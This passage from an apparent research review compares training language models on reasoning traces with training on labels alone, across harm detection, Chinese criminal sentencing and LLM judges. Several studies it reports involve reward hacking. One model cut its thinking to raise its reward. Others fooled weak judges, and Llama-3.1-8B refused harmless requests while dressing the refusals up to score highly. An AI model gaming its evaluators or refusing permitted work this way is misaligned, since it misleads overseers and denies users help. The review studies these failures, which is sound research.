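- Align: the same two kinds of example, paired in each batch, with a separate loss for each

The separate losses (averages of the training error) keep a long rationale from outweighing its label. If a label has 2 tokens and its rationale has 240, the label supplies less than 1% of the terms in the usual average, and the loss can look low while the model still gets many labels wrong. Align averages over the label tokens and the rationale tokens separately, then adds the two results:

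L = (1/T_y) Σ ℓ(label tokens) + (1/T_r) Σ ℓ(rationale tokens)

Here ℓ is the usual −log probability of the correct token, and T_y and T_r are the numbers of label and rationale tokens in the batch. The two averages count equally, however long the rationales are. *Balanced Thinking* (2026) and *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) have since used separate weights for the same reason, the first for models that read images and the second for safety filters.

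Shi and colleagues first trained each model on a single task and tested it on new examples of that task. These are the average scores over five tasks and three runs:

| Training | How the model answers | 0.5B parameters | 1.8B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-Only | Directly | 73.39 | 80.55 | 88.51 | 91.38 |
| Reason | After a rationale | 61.25 | 67.95 | 80.02 | 87.03 |
| Explain | Directly | 68.09 | 75.44 | 84.42 | 89.88 |
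| Mix | Directly | 70.47 | 77.96 | 86.98 | 90.99 |
| Align | Directly | 77.03 | 83.49 | 88.81 | 91.78 |
| Align | After a rationale | 65.50 | 72.40 | 81.81 | 88.08 |

The usual form of trace supervision did worse than label-only training at every size, by 12 points for the smallest model and 4 for the largest. Only Align beat label-only training at every size, and its advantage shrank to 0.3 points at 7B. When the label loss's share of the two losses' combined weight fell from a half to a quarter, the 7B model dropped slightly below label-only training.

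Reason's poor result is only partly due to rationales outweighing the labels in training. Explain gives a rough measure of this effect, because it also trains on both but has the model answer before writing anything. Explain lowered scores by 5.3 points at the smallest size and 1.5 at the largest, less than half as much as Reason did. The rest of Reason's drop seems to come from writing the rationale before answering. Even the Align models, which had gained from training on rationales, did worse when they wrote one first.

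To find out why, annotators examined 400 cases in which the 7B Align model was right when it answered directly and wrong after a rationale. Most of the errors were misreadings, and few were faulty logic. In one case, the model had to judge whether this comment supported a ban on motorcycles and electric bikes: "Support, was hit by an electric cycle on the sidewalk". The model took "support" to mean support for riding on the sidewalk, then reasoned correctly from that misreading to the wrong answer, "against". A longer analysis gives a model more chances to misread something, and a single misreading can make its answer wrong.

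### What happened on held-out tasks

For the held-out tests, Shi and colleagues trained new copies without the tested type of task, and all the copies answered directly.

| Held-out task | Model size | Before training | Label-Only | Align | Align's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 0.5B | 15.0 | 28.2 | 39.4 | 11.2 |
| | 1.8B | 39.2 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 4.1 |
| | 7B | 72.2 | 80.8 | 81.4 | 0.6 |
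| Stance | 0.5B | 30.3 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 6.5 |
| | 1.8B | 46.7 | 67.8 | 74.3 | 6.5 |
| | 7B | 71.5 | 87.0 | 89.4 | 2.4 |
| Chinese linguistics (metaphors, grammatical errors) | 0.5B | 7.7 | 26.9 | 41.1 | 14.2 |
| | 1.8B | 23.2 | 43.5 | 47.1 | 3.6 |
| | 7B | 37.0 | 52.4 | 53.2 | 0.8 |
| Reading with common sense | 0.5B | 40.1 | 43.6 | 44.2 | 0.6 |
| | 1.8B | 53.6 | 56.7 | 59.2 | 2.5 |
| | 7B | 67.3 | 72.6 | 73.1 | 0.5 |

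On four tasks that were new to the models, training with rationales and labels beat training with labels alone in all twelve comparisons. The average advantage was 8.1 points for the smallest models, 4.2 for the middle size and 1.1 for the largest. When the models had trained on those same tasks, the advantage was smaller at every size, at 4.4, 3.6 and 0.3 points.

A developer who tested only the trained tasks would probably have given up on rationales, because the usual way of using them lowered scores and even the best way added almost nothing for a 7B model. The held-out results support the opposite conclusion, but they come from a different method than the one that lowered scores. Shi and colleagues didn't test Reason on held-out tasks, and Align also won on the trained tasks, so no single method in the study was shown to be worse on the trained task and better on new ones.

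The rationales may have taught habits of reading, or considerations to look for, that apply to more than one task, which would explain the held-out gains. The models answered directly, so they could use what they had learned without writing it down. But the study had no control with irrelevant rationales of the same length, and *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) cites earlier work in which the gains from training on a teacher's traces remained after the traces were shuffled. Each held-out result also comes from a single run. At 7B, three of the four advantages are below one point and could be noise.

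Shi and colleagues also compared their 7B model with an untrained 72B model. The 7B Align copy narrowly beat the 72B model on reading comprehension (81.4 against 80.0) and stance (89.4 against 89.2). But the label-only copy also beat the 72B model on reading comprehension, and the 72B model stayed ahead on linguistics, where it scored 58.2, and on reading with common sense, where it scored 84.6.

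Another limitation is that the teacher model was given the label when it wrote each rationale. In a pilot test, the researchers gave it the wrong label for two questions, "What's the meaning of lily?" and "What does lily mean?", and it wrote a rationale for why they didn't match. The data are all in Chinese, and the Qwen1.5 models are far behind current ones. The benefit shrank as the models grew, so it may be even smaller in a modern system.

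### Does difficulty decide?

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, compared the Reason format with label-only training on 18 datasets, using LLaMA-2-7B. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales without seeing the labels, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer. Training on rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets, as it has in harm detection, but raised it by more than 40 points on each of the four mathematical datasets.

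Zhu and colleagues argue that rationales help more on harder tasks, and they offer a formula for predicting the gain:

gain = 0.673 − 0.803 × label-only accuracy

(The paper prints a plus sign, which would predict a gain of over 100 points for a model with 50% accuracy.) By this formula, rationales should help when accuracy after label-only training is below about 84%.

The formula does not predict the results from Shi and colleagues. Their smallest label-only model scored 56.61 on reading with common sense, so rationales should have added about 22 points, but Reason scored 15 points lower. The two studies used different models, and Zhu and colleagues took a majority vote over ten attempts at each question, which may explain some of the mismatch. More likely, the formula depends heavily on the mathematical datasets, where the gains were very large. Written steps may not help when a task is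 hard because the text is easy to misread, even though Sprague and colleagues found that such steps help when the difficulty is calculation.

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the rationales with blank sequences of the same length, and accuracy returned to roughly the label-only level. They conclude that the content of the rationales had lowered accuracy. However, a model quickly learns to produce blanks, which then stop competing with the label, so the test doesn't rule out that the rationales lowered accuracy by drowning out the label.

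One of their examples shows how sensible reasoning can lead to a wrong label. A news item reported that Sun Microsystems had postponed a conference. The model reasoned that the story was about a company's decisions and chose "business", but the dataset's label was "science and technology". Both answers are defensible, and which one counts as correct depends on the dataset's convention. A model can learn that convention from labels alone but can't work it out by reasoning about the story. Training on rationales still had one clear benefit. On 12 of the 18 datasets, the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely than after label-only training.

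The effect of rationales also depends on the model. In *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025), a study of industrial equipment monitoring, removing rationales from training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's performance by 5.2% but slightly improved Ministral-8B's. Training only on labels can also weaken abilities that accuracy doesn't measure. In *TLRD* (2026), a study of models trained on tables of data, models trained only on labels made some competitive predictions but almost completely lost the ability to explain them.

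### Longer thinking about other minds

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or intend. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it in five models that reason at length before answering and four that don't. On ToMATO, a benchmark built from conversations, the non-reasoning model scored higher in every pairing. Qwen3-8B, for instance, scored 0.705 with its reasoning mode off and 0.648 with it on. On ToMBench, which covers a wider range of mental states, the reasoning model scored higher in every pairing.

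The largest effects were on HiToM, which asks questions such as where Ann thinks Ben thinks an object is. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 at its lowest effort setting and 0.693 at its highest. DeepSeek-R1's errors clustered in replies of 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Gong and colleagues call this a collapse caused by slow thinking, but harder questions also produced longer replies. A simpler possible cause is the 2,048-token cap the researchers set on replies where a model allowed it. That is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, so some of the failures may be replies that were cut off. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score rose from 0.481 to 0.706, which could be explained by either less slow thinking or fewer cut-off replies.

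Shorter reasoning did help. Prompting DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, to think step by step raised its HiToM score from 0.665 to 0.723. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) also found evidence in favour of reasoning models, which coped better with reworded and altered versions of classic psychological tests. They attribute this to the models finding the right answer more reliably and see no sign of a new kind of social reasoning.

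Most theory-of-mind questions still have a fixed answer, but *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) used questions that don't, such as how to decide which of two patients gets the only ventilator. Seven models answered 45 items, including controls with definite answers, at five lengths of reasoning. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the unsettled questions by 17.3 points (95% credible interval 7.7 to 25.5), with no such drop on the controls. The effect was clearest in the capable mid-sized and large models, weaker in the two frontier systems, and absent or reversed in the two weakest models. Accuracy on an unsettled question can only mean agreement with a scoring rule, so the size of the drop depends partly on that rule.

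Bogdan varied only the prompt, so training on good traces might still remove the loss of accuracy. The results from Shi and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because even their best-trained models answered more accurately without writing a rationale first.

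## Recognising harmful content and deciding court cases

Whether a post is harmful often depends on what it implies, so recognising harm is closer to judgement than most reading tasks are. In *MuPHI* (May 2026), Saha, Suresh and colleagues studied images whose harm comes from the combination of picture and caption. The words "strange food tastes" and a picture of someone eating with chopsticks are each harmless alone, but together they mock East Asian food. The same picture with the caption "lunch break" is benign.

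The researchers used four datasets. They built one, MuPHI, with 659 harmful and 971 benign pairs covering hate speech, physical harm, pornography and fraud, and kept 96 pairs for testing. The other three already existed: Facebook Hateful Memes (FHM), Harm-C (on Covid-19) and Harm-P (on politics). The score is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and benign images. For harmful images, F1 combines the share of a model's "harmful" labels that are correct with the share of harmful images it detects. A model that always gives the same answer scores 33.3 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and benign images.

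To produce rationales, three models received each image with its correct label and argued for that label. A fourth model merged their arguments into one text, which for MuPHI averaged about 115 words. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, when tested on new examples from the dataset it had trained on:

| Training | MuPHI | FHM | Harm-C | Harm-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
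| None | 47.6 | 53.0 | 34.7 | 43.3 |
| None, prompted to reason step by step | 53.9 | 43.3 | 44.8 | 42.6 |
| SFT on labels | 90.0 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 |
| SFT on labels and rationales | 78.4 | 61.9 | 38.3 | 54.3 |
| RL, rewarding the verdict | 95.8 | 77.9 | 55.0 | 61.5 |
| RL, rewarding the verdict and the reasoning | 96.9 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 67.7 |

Adding rationales to SFT lowered the score on three of the four datasets, much as it did on trained language tasks, and raised it slightly on FHM. On Harm-C, the model trained with rationales scored below chance and less than 4 points above the untrained model, so it seems to have learned very little from the labels. The long rationales may have outweighed the one-word labels in the training loss, but Saha and colleagues didn't test this by giving the label a separate loss.

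The researchers' explanation is that the model learned a template for writing rationales. In one example, a printer produces two $100 bills under the words "look like a million bucks". The rationale-trained model described both the printer and the caption correctly but missed the reference to counterfeiting. It read the combination as a message of "financial empowerment" and called it benign.

Written steps can also draw a model's attention away from the combination of picture and caption. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 to describe each separately before judging the pair, its MuPHI score fell from 81.1 to 77.7. All five new errors were harmful pairs it called benign. The same prompt raised the much weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 47.6 to 75.6.

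It is uncertain how much rationales lower the scores, because the paper gives several label-only scores for the same model. These are 74.2, 78.0 and 82.8 on Harm-C, and 66.0, 74.5 and 88.8 on Harm-P, all well above the scores with rationales. On FHM, the score with rationales is slightly above one label-only score but below a second one of 73.7.

### Rewarding the reasoning instead of copying it

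For RL, Saha and colleagues started from the copy trained on labels. Rewarding only the verdict worked well on MuPHI and FHM, but lowered the Harm-C score from 74.2 to 55.0. They then added a second, smaller model to check the reasoning. This checker reads the caption, the reasoning and the verdict, but never receives the image or the correct label. It gives 0 to 3 points for each of three questions:

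- Does the reasoning connect a specific part of the picture with specific words in the caption?
- Does each step rest on evidence that the model has already described?
- Does the verdict follow from the reasoning?

The reward is then

R = R_out + 0.4 × c × (points / 9)

where R_out is 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and c is 1 for a right verdict and 0.25 for a wrong one. A right verdict with full marks for reasoning earns 1.4, and one with 3 points earns about 1.13. A wrong verdict never earns more than −0.9, however good the argument sounds.

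The check helps most obviously when all eight attempts at an image reach the right verdict. If only the verdict counts, all eight earn the same reward, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from that image. With the check, it can still learn from the better-argued attempts. The check raised the score from 55.0 to 77.0 on Harm-C and by 1.1 points on MuPHI, or about one image out of 96.

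Copying a rationale might fail where rewarding good reasoning succeeds because SFT weights every word of the rationale equally. A student can reproduce nearly all of it and still get wrong the few words that connect the picture to the caption. SFT also never penalises the student for its own misreadings, whereas in RL a misreading that leads to the wrong verdict reduces the model's reward.

The comparison doesn't isolate these reasons, because the RL copies had also gone through a stage of training on labels alone. Without that stage, an earlier form of the method scored 79.5 on MuPHI, barely more than the 78.4 from copying rationales. But with another model, LLaVA-1.5, RL without the label stage scored 78.5 and copying rationales scored 45.0, so label training isn't the whole explanation. It is also unclear whether RL beats training on labels alone, because the highest label-only scores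 on Harm-C and Harm-P are above the best RL scores.

### Images from other datasets

Training on one dataset and testing on another is a better test of whether a model has learned to reason about harm. The earlier form of the method, which scored reasoning with fixed rules instead of a checking model, beat label-only training in 10 of 12 of these dataset pairs, by an average of 8.6 points.

That average is misleading because the whole gain comes from three of the twelve pairings. In those three, the label-only model had trained on Harm-C and scored about 33 on each of the other datasets, which suggests that it was giving nearly every image the same answer. In the other nine, RL did very slightly worse on average because of one large loss. After training on FHM, the RL copy scored 56.4 on MuPHI, while the label-only copy scored 79.8. Saha and colleagues suggest that FHM prepares a model poorly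 for fraud or physical harm because it consists mainly of hate speech, but the label-only copy had trained on the same images. The median gain over all twelve pairings was about 3 points.

The researchers also left one kind of harm out of training at a time and tested on it. RL did better than label-only training in all four cases, scoring 44.4 against 32.0 on physical harm, for example. But the test image counts add up to the total number of harmful images in that version of MuPHI, so the tests apparently contained no benign ones. A model could therefore have scored higher by calling more images harmful.

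With the checking model in place, Saha and colleagues trained three models on MuPHI and averaged their scores on the other three datasets:

| Model | SFT on labels | RL, verdict only | RL, verdict and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.0 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.2 | 54.7 | 53.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 57.7 | 55.5 | 53.9 |

RL slightly improved transfer to unfamiliar images for two models and reduced it for the third. When training included the check on reasoning, a separate LLM judge rated the reasoning on the familiar MuPHI images slightly higher. But the check made no measurable difference to verdicts on unfamiliar images, since scores varied by about 2.3 points between runs.

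### Distilled traces for memes

In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (June 2026), Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues found a small gain from traces. They used FHM and ArMeme, a set of Arabic images labelled as propaganda, not propaganda, not a meme, or other. Their model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, already reasoned in writing before they trained it.

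GPT-4.1 was given the correct labels when it wrote the traces. Without them, it classified only about 70% of ArMeme's test images correctly, so it was probably often justifying labels it would not have predicted. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. "Detailed labels" name the group attacked or the propaganda technique.

| SFT data | FHM, after SFT | FHM, after RL | ArMeme, after SFT | ArMeme, after RL |
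|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and explanations | 75 | 78 | 43 | 57.9 |
| The same, plus detailed labels | 77 | 79 | 51 | 55.7 |
| The same, plus detailed labels and traces | 78 | 79 | 54 | 57.7 |

The last two rows differ only in the traces, so the design isolates the effect of adding them. It doesn't compare traces with labels alone, because every copy also learned to write an explanation after its verdict. The copies may already have learned from those explanations much of what a trace could teach. The copies without traces may also have done worse because they were trained with an empty thinking section, which is unusual for a model built to think before answering.

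The gain from traces after SFT was 1 point on FHM and 3 points on ArMeme, from a single run each, and the paper's significance tests don't cover it. After RL, the trace-trained copy did no better than the best copy without traces on either dataset. The closest model to a label-only control is Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a related model that Kmainasi and colleagues trained only to classify. It scored 77 on FHM and 59.4 on ArMeme, where it beat every copy in the table.

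RL also shortened the model's replies on ArMeme, sometimes removing the thinking entirely, while its reward kept rising. The researchers call this reward hacking and countered it with a bonus for thinking of at least a minimum length. The bonus raised macro-F1 to 80 on FHM and 59.7 on ArMeme, but it hardly changed accuracy on ArMeme, which was 72.9% without the bonus and 72.6% with it. Accuracy had been 70.3% before RL, so the model reached more correct verdicts with less written thinking, and much of that thinking was probably unnecessary.

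### Four steps to a criminal sentence

Courts have an established order for deciding a criminal case, whereas no one has set one for thinking about a meme. In *JPO* (August 2026), Kang, Liu and colleagues used the courts' order to train models to predict the outcomes of Chinese criminal cases. Their method, Juris Policy Optimization, has the model write out four steps: extracting the relevant facts, finding the articles of law that apply, determining the charge, and working out the sentence.

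In one case, a man pushed his neighbour during an argument over drainage pipes and broke the neighbour's leg. The model listed these facts, cited Article 234 of the Criminal Law and chose the charge of intentional injury. It predicted 10 months in prison, while the court had imposed 12 months.

Training began with SFT on 239,515 recent cases. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote the four steps for each case after seeing the actual judgment. RL followed on another 9,691 cases, with three parts to the reward. Correct articles, charges and sentences in the required format made up 75% of it, and the presence and length of the four steps about 6%. The remaining 19% was for consistency:

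- whether a simple statistical model would expect the chosen articles from the facts
- whether a lookup table links those articles to the chosen charge
- whether the sentence is typical for that charge

All three consistency scores are calculated from the case facts and the model's predicted articles, charge and sentence. Unlike the checker for harmful images, this reward does not examine the argument itself. In the drainage-pipe case, the model reduced the sentence on the grounds that the man had surrendered voluntarily, although no surrender appears in the printed facts.

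These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,396 new cases:

| Training | Articles (F1) | Charges (F1) | Sentence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.573 | 0.211 |
| SFT on four-step traces | 0.893 | 0.871 | 0.422 |
| SFT, then RL | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.551 |

The sentence score is exp(−3 × |predicted − actual| / actual), so a prediction of 10 months scores 0.61 if the court imposed 12. Scores rose in the same order on two older collections of cases. Three legal experts, who didn't know which model had written which text, accepted 70% of the sentencing steps from the model trained with RL after SFT and 47% of those from the model trained with SFT alone.

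Kang and colleagues didn't train a copy of the model on the same judgments without traces, so most of the large jump after SFT could come from seeing nearly 240,000 verdicts. The teacher's legal skill seems to have contributed little. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the traces for its own training, the sentence score ended at 0.532, compared with 0.551 with the usual teacher and 0.558 with Claude Opus 4.8.

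The researchers tested a smaller model with parts of the method removed. It scored 0.536 on sentencing with the full method, 0.512 without the reward for the four steps, and 0.481 without the consistency reward. Ordinary RL that rewarded only the outcome gave 0.454, and SFT alone gave 0.391. The consistency reward clearly helped, but its sentencing part gives the highest reward to sentences near the average for the charge, so the model may have learned what courts usually impose without getting better at weighing the circumstances of a case.

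It also mattered whether the teacher reasoned towards the verdict or backwards from it. Legal collaborators took 500 cases and changed one decisive fact in each, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of drugs. The untrained model changed its answer in the expected direction in 43% of cases, the SFT copy in 61% and the RL copy in 83%. When the teacher had argued backwards from the verdict, the RL copy did so in only 60%. Its sentence score fell by just 0.029, so accuracy on ordinary cases would hardly have revealed the difference.

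The test shows that the verdict responds to the facts. Kang and colleagues also take it as evidence that the traces drive the prediction, but the test changed the case rather than the trace, so the model could have responded to the new fact without relying on its written steps.

### Is a legal template reusable?

In a criminal case, the facts limit which articles of law apply, the articles largely determine the charge, and the charge sets the range of possible sentences. The same questions arise in each case, so a model that has learned them doesn't have to work out what to consider every time. If reasoning traces can teach a reusable list of considerations, criminal cases are a good place to look for evidence of it.

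Kang and colleagues compared their four steps with other ways of organising the trace, repeating the whole training each time:

| Form of the trace | Articles (F1) | Charges (F1) | Sentence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form reasoning | 0.921 | 0.907 | 0.503 |
| Three steps, with no separate sentencing step | 0.928 | 0.914 | 0.517 |
| Tree of legal issues | 0.931 | 0.918 | 0.525 |
| Four steps | 0.937 | 0.928 | 0.551 |

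Reasoning in the four-step legal order did best, but free-form reasoning came close on articles and charges. The researchers also adapted the reward to each form of reasoning, so part of the four-step order's advantage may come from a reward that suited it better.

They then tested the trained models on harder cases without retraining. The RL copy's F1 on charges fell from 0.928 to 0.836 when one defendant faced several charges, and to 0.724 when there were several defendants. It stayed ahead of the SFT copy throughout, by about 0.10 on sentencing. Both copies had learned the four steps, so the comparison shows that the benefit of RL carried over, but not how much the template itself helped. Cases with several defendants require the model to go through the steps separately for each person, which it had never practised.

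The law sets the order of the questions but leaves more discretion over the last one, the sentence. The average case in the training collection involves 1.04 articles and 1.02 charges, so getting from article to charge is often close to looking it up. Deciding how many months a confession should take off a sentence requires judgement, and the model did worst at sentencing. Of its remaining errors, 25% had the right charge but the wrong sentencing range, and another 17% involved incomplete reasoning about mitigating or aggravating circumstances.

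A fixed order also isn't enough by itself. The failed rationale about the printer had one, moving from describing the evidence to inferring its meaning to giving the verdict. The legal steps differ because each answer rules out many possible answers to the next question. Hiring has no such sequence, since a candidate's experience doesn't determine how much weight their references deserve. Kang and colleagues tested only Chinese criminal cases, and they expect a field with a different structure to need new consistency rules and rewards.

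## Models that judge the quality of other models' answers

An LLM judge is a language model that evaluates other models' answers, either by scoring a single answer or by picking the better of two. Developers use LLM judges where no program can check the answer, as with an essay, a piece of advice or a short story. Either kind of judge can write a reasoning trace before its verdict or give the verdict straight away.

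In RL, the judge's scores replace the check for correctness. Suppose a model writes eight essays on the same question, and the judge gives four of them a score of 7 and the other four a score of 5. Training then makes essays like the first four more likely, whatever the reason for their higher scores. If the judge overrates essays with headings, the model will learn to write headings.

The problem is easy to see in mathematics, where true accuracy is known. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026), Wang trained small models on school word problems with rewards from judges that answered only yes or no. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the smallest model's acceptance rate on new problems rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a stronger, 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy ended where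 it began.

Judging accurately is harder when the judge's scores are used as a reward than when the judge scores a fixed set of answers. The model in training keeps producing new kinds of answers, and training reinforces any that the judge overrates.

### The same scores, with and without the traces

Liu, Yu and colleagues ran this harder test in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge, whose scores they defined as correct. The model reasoned about each answer, then scored it from 0 to 9 in whole numbers. The first priority in its instructions was carrying out the user's request precisely, followed by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness.

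The researchers then trained smaller Qwen3 models to judge in the same way, on about 164,000 examples. One group learned by SFT to predict the scores alone. The other learned by SFT to reproduce the gold-standard judge's traces as well as its scores, and then went through RL with this reward:

reward = (81 − (predicted score − correct score)²) / 81

The 81 is the largest possible squared error, 9². If the correct score is 8 and the judge predicts 5, the reward is (81 − 9) / 81, or about 0.89. An invalid score earns −1. Near misses therefore lose little reward, while malformed output loses a lot. RL mainly reduced malformed output, which fell from 5% to 10% of the reasoning judges' outputs after SFT, for example because they never stopped, to fewer than 1% after RL. Because that was its main effect, the comparison is close to one between trace supervision and label-only training, although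 only the reasoning judges had RL.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 models generally agreed with gpt-oss-120b more when they reasoned first. Fine-tuning removed most of that difference. Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give:

| Judge | Training | Agreement | Result when used as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Scores | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
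| Qwen3-14B, with rubrics | Scores | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-4B | Traces and scores, then RL | 85.9 | High scores from gpt-oss-120b |
| Qwen3-8B | Traces and scores, then RL | 89.3 | High scores from gpt-oss-120b |
| Qwen3-4B | RL only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-8B | RL only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |

For the last column, Liu and colleagues used each judge to train other models, including Llama-3.1-8B, for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the average of the judge's possible scores, weighted by the probability it gave each one. For example, a judge that put 60% probability on a score of 7 and 40% on 8 gave a reward of 7.4.

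Most models trained with judges that had learned only scores eventually earned the full 9 from their own judge, but gpt-oss-120b's scores for the same models peaked and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting away from the original model didn't help.

With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's scores kept rising along with the judge's own, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge produced far better-rated models than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, even though it agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less on the fixed test. Among the reasoning judges, only the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, led to hacking, and the hacking was milder than with its non-reasoning counterpart.

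### Reasoning alone was not enough

The last two rows of the table show that a judge needs more than the ability to reason. These judges wrote reasoning traces, but developed them through RL without seeing the gold-standard judge's traces. The 4-billion-parameter version came within a point of its trace-trained counterpart in agreement, yet models trained with it hacked the reward much as models trained with non-reasoning judges did. Using Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning also produced little improvement.

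Liu and colleagues also tried giving a non-reasoning judge rubrics written by the gold-standard judge, gpt-oss-120b. Each rubric was a list of points to check for one request, and the smaller judge received it both in training and in use. The smaller judge had the highest agreement in the table but still failed as a reward, so the rubrics were evidently no substitute for reasoning traces. One likely reason is that gpt-oss-120b wrote each rubric from the request alone, whereas in its traces it worked through the faults of particular answers.

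Judges trained on longer reasoning traces gave better rewards. The researchers trained three 8-billion-parameter judges on traces written at low, medium and high effort, which averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Models trained with the low-effort judge hacked the reward most severely, those trained with the medium-effort judge did better, and those trained with the high-effort judge did best. The researchers didn't train any judge on shuffled traces or on traces written for other answers, so length alone may account for part of the improvement. It can't account for all of it, since the judges trained by RL alone also wrote traces and still failed.

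### The highly rated answers did not do the task

When Liu and colleagues read the high-scoring answers, they found that Llama-3.1-8B had learned to get high scores from judges without doing what users asked. It refused harmless requests and surrounded each refusal with text that made it look correct. More than 100 answers they inspected followed this pattern. gpt-oss-120b had already been instructed to mark down answers written to win a high score, and several rounds of stricter instructions made no difference.

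The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model in the widely used benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The Llama model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing questions, and only one of the 28 models in the comparison, OpenAI's o3, scored higher. On the harder technical questions, it scored 39.1%. Another Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, used a similar trick to score 90.8% on the creative-writing questions and 86.2% on the technical ones. The method worked less well on this benchmark with the other starting models.

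This changes the meaning of the earlier result, because it shows that the traces taught the smaller judges something the scores had not. Judges trained on either traces or scores agreed with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers, but only those trained on traces kept agreeing when the answers became strange. A fixed test would have missed this form of transfer. However, gpt-oss-120b had badly misjudged those strange answers, so the judges trained on its traces had learned its weaknesses along with the rest of its way of judging.

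So the experiment supports the claim that traces pass on a way of judging, but not that they pass on good judgement. The researchers couldn't tell the two apart from a high score from gpt-oss-120b, and noticed the difference only by reading the answers themselves.

### An experiment that favoured judges without reasoning

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. Its judges compared pairs of short stories. The reference judge, a Qwen3-32B model trained on Reddit votes, agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of new pairs. Smaller judges learned from its verdicts, either by SFT on the verdicts alone or by RL with written reasoning.

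The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every size. But when the judges supplied rewards for training writing models, those without reasoning produced better-rated writers in seven of eight matched settings. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the writer trained with the non-reasoning judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961, while the one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. Elo ratings are calculated from pairwise comparisons, as in chess.

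These reasoning judges were trained by RL alone, like the judges that failed in Liu and colleagues' study, so the two studies are compatible. In a side test, Raychev and colleagues also trained a judge on traces that Qwen3-32B wrote in its reasoning mode. Its accuracy was 64.7%, compared with 60.0% for the untrained judge and 83.2% after RL. But the reference judge gives its verdicts without reasoning, so the traces could not show how it reached them.

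In both studies, the judges that produced the best rewards worked the same way as the reference judge, which reasons in the first study and answers directly in the second. Two judges of the same kind may share weaknesses, and a model that exploits a shared weakness will score well with both. Independent human ratings of the final models would have tested for this, but neither study collected them. Raychev and colleagues repeated some comparisons with a different model as the judge, but the results were inconclusive overall.

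### Where reasoning helps a judge

Most comparisons of judges with and without reasoning use fixed tests, which measure accuracy but not resistance to hacking. They do show which kinds of verdict benefit. In September 2025 Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. These are the accuracies of the 4-billion-parameter model on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer:

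| Category | Direct verdict | Direct verdict, with a rubric | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 93.2 | 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 60.1 | 68.9 | 78.8 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 95.3 | 87.7 |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 77.1 | 78.5 | 96.1 |

In Jayarao and colleagues' figures, the gain was larger in mathematics and code than on Chat Hard at all three model sizes, although they write that Chat Hard consistently shows the largest gap. The gain of almost 19 points on Chat Hard is still notable, because it covers everyday requests. Many of its pairs contain one answer that follows the instructions and a more polished one that doesn't, so a careful check can often identify the better answer.

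On safety, by contrast, a rubric helped more than reasoning did. A rubric improved the 4-billion-parameter judge's verdicts by 11 points, while reasoning improved them by less than 4. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the gains were 13 points from a rubric and 0.1 from reasoning. The researchers' explanation is that safety verdicts depend on a policy, which a model can't work out by thinking harder. Similarly, the right label for the news item that could be filed under business or technology depended on a convention.

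Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter judge's verdicts less sensitive to irrelevant changes. When the researchers padded the worse answer with extra words, the verdict stayed the same 83% of the time with reasoning and 74% without. When they swapped the order of the answers, it stayed the same 91% of the time with reasoning and 83% without.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) extended the comparison to three benchmarks and models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's overall accuracy from 82.2% to 87.9% but used about six times as many tokens. The gains were again largest in mathematics and code. They were small on questions of knowledge and safety, and in some cases reasoning lowered accuracy.

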